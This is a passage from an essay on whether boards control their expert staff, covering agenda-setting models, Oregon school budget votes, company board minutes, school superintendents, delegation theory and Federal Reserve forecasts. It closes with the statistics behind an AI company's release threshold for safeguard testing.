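Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law sets the fallback and that the official cannot change it. Inside an organisation, the fallback often depends on when a question comes up. Three years ago, the hospital's old machine rarely broke down, and the board might have valued keeping it as much as spending 30. If the staff had proposed a replacement then, they could have got no more than 50, but by waiting until the machine had lost nineteen treatment days in a year, they can get 70.

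This can happen even when staff don't delay on purpose. People tend to ask for new equipment when the old equipment fails, which is also when a board is least able to refuse. Late papers add to the pressure. A board member who dislikes the proposal and has six days to read a 240-page pack has little time to find another option, and voting no means at least two more months with the old machine.

Boards can take back some control over timing by postponing a decision. At two companies that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, the chief executive asked the board to approve an expensive early retirement plan. One told his directors that the board had approved such a plan two years earlier, though many of them had joined since. He gave only a total cost, without explaining what it included, and they approved the plan almost at once. The directors of the other company got detailed costs and still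 wanted to know who would qualify and what kinds of employees would replace them. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, after discussing the answers.

A chief executive can also make the fallback worse by threatening a fight. Two of the boards thought their annual budgets were far too high. One made its chief executive draw up a new budget with large cuts. The other board's chief executive replied that he regarded interference in the budget as close to a vote of no confidence in him, and his board approved the original budget. After his reply, voting no meant a conflict with him and perhaps his departure, as well as a smaller budget.

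### School budgets in Oregon

Testing the model requires many places that vote on similar proposals but have different fallbacks, which Romer and Rosenthal found in Oregon's school districts. A district could raise local tax up to a yearly limit without asking the voters, but needed their approval for anything more. The limit was based on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6% a year, or about 33-fold over sixty years. Many districts had started from little or nothing, so their schools would have almost no local money if voters said no.

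This rule made a good test because today's officials could not change what their district had spent in 1916. If officials use the fallback as a threat, districts with a low 1916 base should now spend more than similar districts with a high one. The base should make no difference if spending matches what the middle voter wants. A district that spent heavily in 1916 may also differ from its neighbours in wealth or population, so the comparison has to allow for such differences.

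*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) fitted a version of the model to budgets and votes across Oregon's districts. Because a district could hold a limited number of further votes after a defeat, the paper could also estimate how much officials learned about the voters from one vote to the next.

A later change in the law provided a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon gave its districts a "safety net" that let them spend at least as many dollars as the year before, even if voters rejected the proposed budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared budgets before and after the change and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts because the fallback changed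 for the whole state at a known date, though other things could have changed in those years too.

Ending the threat may not undo its effects. In the hospital example, if the board approved 70 last year and the new fallback is last year's spending, the hospital keeps spending 70 even if the staff propose nothing. The staff can't get an increase, but the board can't return to 40 until inflation has reduced the real value of 70 to that level or someone else gains the right to make proposals.

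Other research suggests that officials have only partial power over school budgets. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They found that spending was related to the characteristics of the middle voter, but that the decisions of school boards and administrators also mattered. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget votes in 544 New York districts for the 1975–76 school year. Officials in large districts behaved more as if they were seeking the biggest budget they could get, while those in small districts proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted.

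In all these studies the school board is on the same side as the officials, and the residents are in the position of a hospital board facing its staff. But a hospital board can ask questions, postpone the decision or change the proposal, while residents can only vote yes or no. Staff should therefore find it harder to use the fallback against a board than Oregon's officials did against voters.

### The order of votes

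Even a board that has all the options in front of it can end up with different results depending on the order in which it votes on them. Suppose the hospital board is considering the standard machine, the advanced machine and the plan to send patients to the other hospital, which already has an advanced machine. The eleven members fall into three groups:

- Four want treatment on site at a reasonable price. They prefer the standard machine, then the advanced one, then sending patients away.
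- Four want the best technology. They prefer the advanced machine, then sending patients to the hospital that has one, then the standard machine.
- Three want to save money. They prefer sending patients away, then the standard machine, then the advanced one.

In head-to-head votes, the standard machine beats the advanced one by 7 to 4, the advanced machine beats sending patients away by 8 to 3, and sending patients away beats the standard machine by 7 to 4. So whichever option the board chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

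If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option introduced last always wins. Staff who want the advanced machine therefore schedule the first vote between the standard machine and sending patients away. Sending patients away wins that vote and then loses to the advanced machine. The board has considered every option and its members have voted honestly, but the staff have got the result they wanted by choosing the order of the votes.

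Members who look ahead can upset this plan. The three who want to save money like the advanced machine least, and they can see that it will win the second vote if sending patients away wins the first. So they choose the standard machine in the first vote, and it wins both. But staff who expect this can change the order, so that the board first chooses between the two machines and then between the winner and sending patients away. If the standard machine won the first vote, it would lose the second to sending patients away, the last choice of the four members who like the standard machine best. Those four therefore vote for the advanced machine, and the staff get it.

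*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature in which whoever sets the agenda has near-dictatorial power over honest voters and much less over strategic ones. It adds that this literature considers only one type of agenda, and that the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters, when the other types allowed by ordinary parliamentary practice are included.

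Setting the order of votes does not work when the board is choosing a single amount and every member likes amounts less the further they are from his or her ideal. The middle member's ideal then beats every other amount in a head-to-head vote, so it wins no matter when it comes up. The order matters when a choice has several aspects, as this one does with cost, technology and place of treatment.

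Levine and Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to have and of what kinds. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they write that early discussions reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, over which members still disagreed strongly. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They then ran experiments with committees that eliminated options through a series of votes. They concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone, but they did not yet know how wide that range of circumstances was.

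*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up, points out that the effect was well established only in experiments that severely restricted conversation among the members. People who can't talk find it hard to agree on how to get around the agenda, but members of a real board can call each other before a meeting.

Later experiments on chairs who decide the order in which a committee votes on several separate proposals had mixed results. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, gave each member one bonus vote to use on any proposal. Members tended to use it on whatever they cared about most, and control of the order made almost no difference to what people earned. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs arranged the order in their own favour. Members still traded votes and did little to punish the chairs,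 who returned favours more often than other members did.

Letting one person set the agenda also has an advantage. When every option loses to some other option, a committee with open rules could keep amending its decision forever. Romer and Rosenthal note that a controlled agenda always produces a decision.

### Evidence from company minutes

The obvious objection to all of this is that a board can ask for other options. It is the superior body, and if it receives a paper with one proposal, it can send the paper back. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's minutes are useful here because they include what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 decisions and updates herself. Averaged across the eleven companies, the main results were these:

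| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The board had more than one option | 1% of decisions |
| The board voted at least partly against the chief executive | 2.5% of decisions |
| The directors did not all vote the same way | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or a later update | 8% of issues |
| The board made small changes to a proposal | 4.7% of issues |
| The board took an active part in working out what to do | 3.4% of issues |

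No company gave its directors a choice in more than 5% of decisions. Still, in 63% of the meetings the boards asked for information, took an initiative, or did not vote fully with the chief executive. They were most active on audits, contracts, and personnel and benefits. They voted at least partly against the chief executive in 4.5% of decisions on personnel and benefits, but in only 1% of those on business matters. Strategy made up about 1% of everything they discussed.

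The minutes also contain explicit requests for alternatives, so directors knew they could ask. But the directors who asked usually wanted management to tell them which alternative it preferred. In one rare case, a board got a real choice between two sets of assumptions that would have dramatically changed the company's financial reports. People inside and outside the company disagreed about which set was right. The directors refused to choose and demanded that the two sides agree on one set and bring it to them for approval. They decided only after the dispute had dragged on for months and they could no longer avoid it.

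This makes it hard to blame management alone when a board is given a single option. Some directors prefer this, because choosing between technical alternatives means they could be wrong about something they don't understand well. The objection is right about the boards' powers, but the effect of those powers depends on whether directors want to use them.

What a board can choose also depends on who draws up the alternatives. If the hospital board asks for three options, the staff can offer 10, 70 and 95. The board will still have nothing better than 70, though the staff's paper will look more balanced than before. To get 40, the board has to ask for a proposal at 40, or at least for the best plan the staff can make at that price.

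The minutes do not cover conversations outside the boardroom. Some chief executives may have found out what the directors wanted and written it into the single proposal, so a high approval rate could partly reflect the directors' own wishes. The companies were also unusual, because the state wholly owned nine of the eleven. Ministers appointed the directors, who got between $185 and $350 a meeting, and reappointment did not depend on how well they or the company had done. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The study compares boards with chief executives, so it does not show how many of the proposals began with specialists lower in the company.

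Boards do sometimes write their own options. At one company, management asked the board to approve its rules on which employees got a car. One director pushed for a closer look. Over two meetings, the board discussed which ranks should have which cars and what other companies did, then adopted a new policy, which the company put into practice. Most directors know enough about cars to do that, but a hospital board that wanted to write its own specification for a radiotherapy machine would have to go back to the physicists for help or find someone equally expert.

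## What a record of unanimous approval proves

People who suspect that a board has lost control often point to its voting record. The Israeli boards voted even partly against the chief executive in only 2.5% of decisions, and a critic might conclude that they hardly needed to meet. The argument usually goes like this:

1. The board approves nearly everything the staff propose.
2. A board that used its own judgement would refuse more often.
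3. So the board is not using its own judgement.
4. If the board is not deciding, the staff are.

A record of unanimous approval proves only that the board approved every proposal it voted on. A board with firm views would have little to refuse if the staff knew those views and wrote their proposals to match, or if both sides wanted the same things. And a board that does leave decisions to others may be following its chief executive or a government rather than its specialist staff.

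A board member can vote yes and still object to how the decision was made. In Education Next's *School Board as Cheerleader, Leader, and Micromanager*, a member of an American school board describes voting to hire a new principal and assistant principal, then telling a reporter that the selection process was flawed because the board had interviewed none of the candidates. The comment upset a colleague, though the vote had gone the way everyone expected.

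### Anticipated reactions

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions. One person can influence another without giving an order, because the other person anticipates the first person's reaction and acts accordingly. Friedrich warned that this kind of influence is hard to study because it leaves so little evidence. Staff follow his rule when they shape or drop proposals in advance to fit what the board will accept. This is usually called anticipation for short.

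Staff can anticipate the board's reaction without giving the board what it wants. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, the hospital's staff wanted 100 but asked for 70, so the board influenced the result, but 70 was no better for the board than keeping the old machine. Staff who were more anxious to please might have asked for the 40 that the board wanted. The board would have approved either request, and the minutes would look the same.

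Friedrich's rule can also explain any voting record. If a board approves everything, its staff must have anticipated its reactions well, and if it refuses something, they must have misjudged them. Anyone who uses the rule to defend a passive board therefore needs separate evidence that the staff changed their plans.

A high approval rate can be weak evidence that staff dominate a board. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that staff dominate a certain board, and that 90% of dominated boards approve at least 97 of every 100 proposals. Suppose 80% of other boards do too, because their staff anticipate what the board will accept or share its aims. When the observer learns that this board approved at least 97 of 100, the chance of dominance rises only to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.48), or about 43%.

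A record of 30 refusals in 100 proposals would be more informative than unanimous approval, because a board dominated by its staff should approve almost everything. But frequent refusals do not prove that a board is in control. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, staff who are unsure what a board wants may do best to ask for too much and accept some refusals.

### How school board members learn to approve

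Researchers have the most material on this question from American school boards. Thomas Eliot's *Toward an Understanding of Public School Politics* (1959) describes how these boards work in theory. Local people elect the board, and the board appoints a superintendent as the district's chief executive. Superintendents usually come from the teaching profession, so they are both specialists and executives, and most of the studies do not separate the two roles.

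Norman Kerr, in *The School Board as an Agency of Legitimation* (1964), argued that in many suburbs the school board, which was supposed to represent the community to the school administration, mostly defended the administration's policies to the community. New members often knew little about the schools and had no clear group of voters behind them. The superintendent and longer-serving members taught them how a board member should behave, and the new members came to see defending the schools as part of the role.

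Some of this teaching was quite open. A 1954 manual that Eliot quotes told members to "champion school needs", even after leaving the board. A 1946 handbook from the superintendents' association warned boards against trying to do the work of trained educators, although Eliot notes that it stressed the board's duty to supervise and criticise more than the manual did.

Members' own stories are similar. *Rethinking the School Board's Role* (ASCD, 1993) describes the call its author received from the superintendent after the election, with congratulations and an invitation to visit. The new member learned that the job was to set "policies" and that the superintendent would supply any information a member needed. A New York member wrote in Education Next that the board's written policy promised newcomers recent reports, minutes and accounts, but the board president and the superintendent said,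 "You're not getting anything."

Using observations, interviews and a survey, Gore found that longer-serving board members were more likely to see themselves as trustees. Members who held this view were more likely to support the superintendent's recommendations and to consider themselves responsible to the superintendent, who is officially responsible to them. This fits Kerr's account, but it would also happen if members who clashed with the superintendent left the board sooner.

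Kerr's argument makes staff dominance harder to define, because the definition takes members' aims as given, and those can change once they join the board. Suppose a member joins the board wanting smaller classes, but after two years of talking to the superintendent she wants new buildings. She is getting what she wants now, but if we go by what she wanted when she was elected, the superintendent has won. It also matters how he changed her mind, since she may simply have learned that the roofs are unsafe.

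For their *School Board and School Superintendent Study, 1968*, Harmon Zeigler and Kent Jennings used a national sample of 492 board members and 81 superintendents, all interviewed in person. Their districts had schools that had taken part in an earlier study of students and parents. Only two of the 83 boards refused. Adding 13 big cities brought the totals to 588 members and 93 superintendents. The questions covered their attitudes to their jobs, personnel policies and relations between the district and the community.

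*Governing American Schools* (Zeigler, Jennings and Peak, 1974) reached much the same conclusion as Kerr, that school boards tended to legitimate the superintendent's policies instead of making their own. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who draws up an agenda or how often members oppose the superintendent, but they are much less useful for finding out which ideas a superintendent dropped because the board would have hated them.

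Education Week (1982) reported a national survey in which more than 80% of superintendents said they controlled the board's agenda, more than 72% said they took the lead in developing policy, and more than 90% considered themselves the board's main source of information. These answers are good evidence that superintendents controlled the agenda and knew more than their boards. But a superintendent who controls the agenda can still fill it with items the board likes.

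### Boyd's reply

William Boyd made this objection in *The Public, the Professionals, and Educational Policy Making* (1976). He argued that superintendents work within a "zone of tolerance", the range of policies the local community will put up with. They have a lot of freedom inside it but run into trouble at its edges, so they learn where the edges are. In a town that largely agrees about its schools, a superintendent may seem all-powerful because nobody opposes his proposals, when in fact he has avoided proposing anything people would oppose.

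Eliot cites Myron Lieberman, a professor who assumed in 1959 that educators shaped the curriculum largely around what they believed local opinion to be. Lieberman thought this was highly unfortunate, and called his article "Let Educators Run Our Schools".

Later descriptions of quiet boards often mention a like-minded community. *Leadership Characteristics of the Ideal School Superintendent* describes a common type, the "sanctioning board", which reflects the values of a homogeneous community. In the Wallace Foundation's *Effective Superintendents, Effective Boards*, Michael Kirst of Stanford University counts two Californian districts, Long Beach and Elk Grove, as successes because teaching had improved in many of their schools. In both districts, the superintendents ran the schools, the boards stayed in the background, and a strong community consensus kept the arrangement going.

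A superintendent who leaves the zone of tolerance risks losing the job. According to *School Board Relations*, boards dismiss fewer than 1% of superintendents a year, though a larger share move to other districts after falling out with the board. A low dismissal rate is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate. Boards may be too timid to dismiss superintendents, or superintendents may be careful enough that boards rarely need to. The board in Riverview Gardens, Missouri, did dismiss its superintendent. According to Eliot, the superintendent campaigned successfully in 1955 to get his friends elected to the board, and he got his job back. If the board voted unanimously after that, the reason could well have been that he had helped choose its members.

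Boyd's argument is incomplete as a defense of boards. A superintendent who worries about parents and taxpayers is responding to the community, and might behave the same way without a board. Zeigler argued in *School Board Research* that most boards are insular, and that researchers who judge them by how well they respond to the public overlook this.

School board members differ from the public on some questions. Houston and Hartney (2025), in *Who's on Board?*, surveyed more than 5,000 members in 3,093 districts. Among members, 59% opposed creating charter schools, which are publicly funded but run largely outside the district's control, and 29% supported it. Among the public, 36% opposed it and 45% supported it. Three-quarters of members gave their own district's schools an A or a B, compared with about half of the public.

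A superintendent who proposes to resist charter schools will therefore please most boards and annoy many voters. The foreword to the survey suggests that boards see charter schools as competition for pupils and money, and the district's employees have the same reason to dislike them. A unanimous vote on this issue does not indicate whether the board or the superintendent has more power.

Asking board members whether they feel powerful doesn't settle the matter either. In the National School Boards Association's *School Boards Speak* (2026), 41 respondents described a strong partnership with their superintendent and 43 described a lack of one. "We're sidelined," one wrote. But Beni, in *An Ethnography of School Board–Superintendent Relationships*, concluded from close observation that how active a board was did not necessarily show how much power it had.

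### Decisions made elsewhere

School boards also approve many things because someone outside the district has already decided them. William Howell (2005), in the introduction to a book on school boards, describes how state and federal governments, courts and teachers' unions took over decisions that boards used to make. Local government supplied 83% of school funding in 1920 and 43% in 2000, and the new state and federal money came with rules. Howell adds that unions have considerable say in which reforms board members will consider.

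The political scientist Lorraine McDonnell told Maxwell (2009), in *An Overlooked Institution Struggles to Remain Relevant*, that school boards were "basically reactive" because they had to respond to so many outside requirements. The Institute for Educational Leadership's *School Boards* (1986) had already reported boards' complaints that state reforms gave them a passive role. If a state requires a certain test and the board votes seven to nil to adopt it, neither the board nor the superintendent has decided anything, so a count of approvals should exclude such votes.

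### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Scholars of American government had a similar argument about Congress, which has formal authority over federal agencies but seldom seemed to use it. Many took the lack of hearings and punishments as a sign that the agencies ran themselves. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran replied that punishment would also be rare if Congress controlled the agencies well. An agency that fears for its budget will try to please the relevant members of Congress, who then have little to punish.

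Their case was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In the 1970s the FTC became more ambitious and proposed rules for whole industries, including limits on television advertising to children. In 1979 and 1980 Congress held hostile hearings, passed a law restricting the agency's powers and briefly let its funding lapse. It looked to many people as though Congress had finally noticed that the agency was out of control.

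Weingast and Moran noticed that the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had changed almost completely between 1976 and 1979. In their view, the agency had been doing what the earlier senators wanted, and the new senators wanted something else. They also compared the subcommittee's earlier voting record with the kinds of cases the FTC brought, and found that the mix of cases shifted as the membership did.

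In his reply, *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), Terry Moe objected that Weingast and Moran worked out in some detail what legislators wanted but paid little attention to the agency. Officials have aims of their own and know things that Congress does not, so the existence of a threat does not show how well it works. Moe also thought the theory neglected other influences on agencies, above all the president.

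The president chooses the FTC's chairman. After two damning reports on the agency in 1969, President Nixon appointed chairmen who set about reforming it. In 1977 President Carter appointed Michael Pertschuk, who had been chief counsel to the Senate Commerce Committee and shared the older senators' enthusiasm for consumer protection. The agency's leadership and the subcommittee were both changing, so it is hard to say how much of the FTC's behaviour came from anticipating Congress.

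Still, Weingast and Moran used better evidence than the number of hearings. They looked for a time when the overseers' aims changed and checked whether the agency's work changed too.

### Two boards with the same record

Two hypothetical hospital boards each voted on 100 staff proposals over five years, approving 97 and refusing three. An auditor is then allowed to read the staff's earlier drafts and emails, and counts the proposals that staff withdrew or rewrote because they expected the board to object.

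| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals drafted | 112 | 101 |
| Withdrawn to suit the board | 12 | 1 |
| Rewritten to suit the board | 13 | 1 |
| Voted on by the board | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 97 | 97 |
| Refused | 3 | 3 |

At the first hospital, staff changed or dropped 25 proposals. If the three proposals the board refused were not among those 25, the board's wishes affected 28 of 112 drafts, or 25%. At the second hospital, the board's wishes affected five of 101 drafts, or about 5%. The approval rate is 97% at both hospitals, so the difference is visible only in the drafts.

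The first board clearly has some influence, but the second board's influence is harder to judge. Its staff may dominate it, they may want the same things it does, or they may have worked with it for so long that they no longer draft proposals it would refuse. In ten years, the first hospital's staff could be withdrawing as few drafts as the second's because they have learned what their board dislikes, without the board having lost any influence.

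Drafts can also make the board look more influential than it is. Physicists who want a $7 million machine may ask for $9 million in the first draft so they have something to give up. The chief executive may have ordered the changes for reasons of her own and told the staff that the board would insist on them. The auditor needs to know who asked for each change, and whether the staff gave up something they cared about.

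### Tests that separate the explanations

Four kinds of evidence are better than the approval rate for judging whether staff dominate a board, and they can be gathered for a hospital, a government agency or an AI company.

| What to look at | If staff dominate | If staff propose what the board wants | If both already agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members with different aims join, and the staff stay | Same proposals, still approved | Proposals change | Disputes start, or proposals change |
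| Drafts written before the vote | Few changes to suit the board | Many changes, at least at first | Few changes |
| Refusing becomes less costly | Proposals move towards the board's wishes, if staff had relied on the threat | Little change | Little change |
| Decisions where staff and board want different things | Staff usually prevail | Board usually prevails | Few such decisions exist |

A change of membership is hard to interpret because other things often change at the same time. Districts that elect different board members may also have different pupils and voters. An opinion article in Education Week (2022) cites Florida State University researchers who found that districts with more Black and Latino leaders reduced suspensions for all students. The board may have caused the fall, but a community that elects such a board may also put pressure on the schools directly.

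Close elections avoid much of this problem, because a district where a candidate barely won should resemble one where a similar candidate barely lost. Hugh Macartney and John Singleton used this method to study North Carolina in *School Boards and Student Segregation* (2018). They found that electing Democrats to the board reduced racial segregation between schools, apparently because boards redrew school attendance zones. If the staff had controlled this decision, the board would presumably have kept approving the same proposals whoever was elected. However, new boards can also replace the superintendent, so a strict test would look only at districts where the superintendent stayed.

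Following the new members for several years would help test Kerr's account of how members learn their role. That account becomes more likely if decisions change after the election and then gradually revert while the same people are still on the board.

The main problem with withdrawn drafts is obtaining them. Staff have little reason to keep a proposal they dropped, and an organisation that expects an audit may start producing drafts for the auditor to see. Interviews with former staff can fill some of the gaps. The most useful question to ask them is what they would have proposed if approval had been certain.

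A yes vote means less when refusing has bad consequences, whether that is a broken machine or, as some IMF Directors feared, repercussions for the member who objects. When Oregon's safety net made refusal less harmful, school officials found it harder to win approval for large budgets, which suggests that they had been relying on the threat of those harms. If large budgets had remained as easy to pass, that would have ruled out the threat as the explanation, but not ignorance, because a board that can refuse safely will still approve a bad proposal if it cannot tell that the proposal is bad.

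The last test needs an issue on which staff and board are known to disagree. Pay is a good choice, since employees want more of it and the board has to find the money. Charter schools are a poor one, for the reasons already given. In *School Boards and Education Production* (2023), Ying Shi and John Singleton used the fact that California randomly assigns the order of names on its ballots, which gives some candidates an advantage by chance. They found that electing one more educator to a school board raised teachers' salaries and reduced charter schooling in the district. If employees had been getting their way on pay regardless of who was on the board, an extra ally should have made little difference. But board members don't need training in education to have an opinion about salaries, and the same boards may have much less say over how the schools teach reading.

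## When a board is right to follow its staff

Letting staff decide can be a board's best choice even when it knows they want something different. In the radiotherapy example built on Crawford and Sobel's model, the need can be anything from zero to $10 million and the physicists always want $1 million too much, so the board can believe only a vague statement of the need. If it let them choose the amount, they would always overspend, but only by $1 million.

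### Advice or delegation

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein found that a superior does better to hand a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice and decide herself, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

Koessler (2008), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a set of lecture slides, works out the case where every amount is equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a bias of b, delegation costs the board b² in expected squared error. Deciding on advice costs

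1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

where n is the number of different messages the staff can credibly send. The first term is the loss from covering many different needs with one message. The second arises because the ranges have to be unequal to keep the staff honest. With a bias of 0.1 the staff can send two messages, so advice costs 0.021 + 0.010, or about 0.031. Delegation costs 0.01.

A board that sets the budget on its physicists' advice spends the right amount on average. But when they say the need is large, it spends $6.5 million whether the hospital needs $3.1 million or $9.9 million. If the physicists control the budget, they always spend too much, but they spend more when the hospital needs more.

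The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error, for different biases.

| Extra amount staff want | Board decides on advice | Staff decide | Staff decide, with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $1.3 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 million | $1.8 million | $1.0 million | $0.9 million |
| $2 million | $2.5 million | $2.0 million | $1.7 million |
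| $3 million | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $2.3 million |
| $4 million | $2.9 million | $4.0 million | $2.7 million |

Without a ceiling, the board loses less by giving the staff the budget than by spending $5 million regardless of the need, as long as their bias is below about $2.9 million. This is true even from $2.5 million upwards, where the board can believe nothing the staff tell it. If the bias is above $2.9 million, the board should spend the $5 million.

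The last column shows delegation with a spending ceiling, which Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) call restricted delegation in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*. The best ceiling in this example is $10 million minus the bias, so staff who want $1 million extra may spend up to $9 million, and staff who want $4 million extra may spend up to $6 million. Delegating with this ceiling works better than the board's own guess until the bias reaches $5 million.

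A board may not know how biased its staff are. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a decision-maker who knows only the largest bias the agent could have, and who wants to limit her losses in the worst case. She should set the agent's discretion as if the bias were that large.

### What delegation requires

Delegation works only if the board leaves the staff's choice alone. If it starts subtracting the extra million from the physicists' requests, they will pad the requests, and the board will soon be getting vague advice again. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) makes the general point that, in this kind of model, a superior whose aims differ at all from her expert's will be willing to override a recommendation. She therefore can't keep the final decision and still get the results of delegation. A board that keeps a promise not to interfere will have a record of unanimous approval.

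Most boards keep at least a veto. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than full delegation unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* reaches the opposite result in a different model, where a veto is better at any level of conflict if it makes the subordinate drop poor projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. A hospital therefore has more use for a veto if its physicists have many pet projects than if they propose the right projects but ask for slightly too much money.

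Many boards can only approve or reject a finished proposal. According to *Accept or Reject*, a superior in that position who has no information of her own gets the same outcome whether she asks her staff for advice or delegates the decision to them. Some poor projects get through either way, and more do if the staff are more biased, but taking the decision back would not help her.

A board that knows something the staff don't has more reason to keep the decision. Chakraborty and Yılmaz (2009), in *Authority, Consensus and Governance*, model an investment whose value depends on operational details known to management and on facts known to the board, such as legal costs. Managers benefit personally if the investment goes ahead. If shareholders can choose how far the board leans towards management, they never gain by giving management the decision. The best board for them often leans partly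 towards management, so that managers are fairly open with it but don't get everything they want. This result is more useful for choosing directors than for directors already in office, who can hardly choose their own leanings.

Staff who expect to decide for themselves may also study the wrong things. Deimen and Szalay (2018) model an expert who chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision, he finds out what is best for himself. If he has to persuade someone else, he may gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and in that case the other person does better to ask for his advice than to delegate the decision to him.

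People can also be more honest than these models assume. In a laboratory experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof paired managers with workers, and only the workers knew which of three projects suited the circumstances. In three of the four possible situations, both sides wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid her 120 and the worker's favourite paid her 10. In theory, managers who delegated did best by allowing a free choice if the chance of this conflict was below 30%, and by forbidding the worker's favourite if it was between 30% and 48%.

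Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But many kept the decision and asked workers for advice, which was more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicted. Workers almost always told the truth when they and their managers wanted the same thing, but distorted the facts when they wanted different things. A board that relies on staff advice may therefore find it helpful most of the time but misleading when the two sides disagree.

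### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

Most of these models assume that staff who look into a question learn the right answer. Real staff make mistakes, so a board has to judge their competence as well as their aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that competence matters even when both sides want exactly the same thing. A superior should be willing to defer on every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the subordinate. She totally trusts him if, whenever she learns that he expects a quantity to be at least some level, she comes to expect at least that level too. A board that always takes 10% off the physicists' forecasts of patient numbers does not totally trust them, so it should not leave every decision to them.

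Economic forecasts are an unusually good way to compare a board's judgement with its staff's. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its members are senior officials who work on the economy full-time, so they are far better informed than a hospital's trustees. The staff of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors prepare a forecast before each meeting, and for many years the committee's members published their own twice a year.

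Christina and David Romer compared the two in *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), using forecasts of inflation, unemployment and real growth from 1979 to 2001. Since the members did not all agree, the Romers took the midpoint of the range that covered most of their forecasts. For each variable they estimated a regression:

actual outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast + error

If the committee's forecast adds nothing to the staff's, c is zero. The Romers found that the committee's forecasts deserved little or no weight, so someone with both forecasts could have ignored the committee's. The members had seen the staff's figures before settling on their own, and on average their changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. The Romers also found some evidence that the committee acted on these changes when it set interest rates.

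This strongly supports deference, since even a board of experts failed to improve on its staff's forecasts. But two forecasts a year make a small sample, and Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that the work was a "first pass". *How Good Are FOMC Forecasts?*, by Franses et al., calls the Romers' assessment controversial and lists some of their paper's harsh words, including "counterproductive" and "apparently useless".

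Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent questioned the comparison itself in *A Defence of the FOMC* (2012). They argued that the committee's published forecasts described a bad case rather than the most likely outcome. In their account, the committee knew that its model of the economy might be wrong, so it chose a policy that would still work tolerably well in that bad case. Similarly, a hospital planner who expects 200 patients in January might prepare 260 beds in case of a flu epidemic. In most years 260 would be a poor prediction of the number of patients, but it could still be the right number of beds to prepare.

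Ellison and Sargent showed that a committee of this kind would produce all the patterns the Romers found, but a committee of mediocre forecasters might produce them too. The direction of the errors is one way to tell the two apart, because a cautious committee should err towards the outcomes it fears, while poor forecasters could miss in any direction. The Fed's committee presented its figures to Congress as ordinary projections, with no warning that they described a bad case.

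*The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) found that in more recent years the committee's members had improved on the staff's forecasts, especially when the economy was weak or the outlook uncertain. A board that decided to follow its staff because of the Romers' findings would have needed to check later whether those findings still held.

### Facts for the staff, values for the board

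If Ellison and Sargent are right, the staff estimated what would probably happen and the committee decided how much to guard against something worse. Many people think boards and staff should divide their work this way in general. The argument runs as follows:

1. A decision depends on facts and on values, including how much risk is acceptable.
2. Staff know more about the facts.
3. The board has the right to choose the values, because it answers for the organisation.
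4. Staff can establish the facts without making the board's value judgements for it.
5. So staff should settle the facts, and the board should settle the values.

The fourth premise is the weakest, as the choice of a safety threshold shows. Suppose an AI company's board decides to release a model only if its safeguards fail in no more than 1 in 100 attempts to extract weapon-making instructions. The safety staff make 300 attempts, and the safeguards hold every time.

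A model that never fails in 300 attempts could still have a failure rate above zero. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with that result is 0.99%, which is under the 1% limit, so the model passes. At 99% confidence it is 1.5%, so the model fails, and the staff would need 459 attempts without a failure to pass it. The choice between 95% and 99% depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one. If the staff choose 95% because it is customary, they have made part of the board's decision about risk.

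The staff also have to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose two of the 300 replies contained a few of the steps but not enough to build anything. If these count as failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 2.1% at 95% confidence. The staff must also choose whether to imitate a curious student with a free afternoon or a skilled team with a month to work.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people need more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

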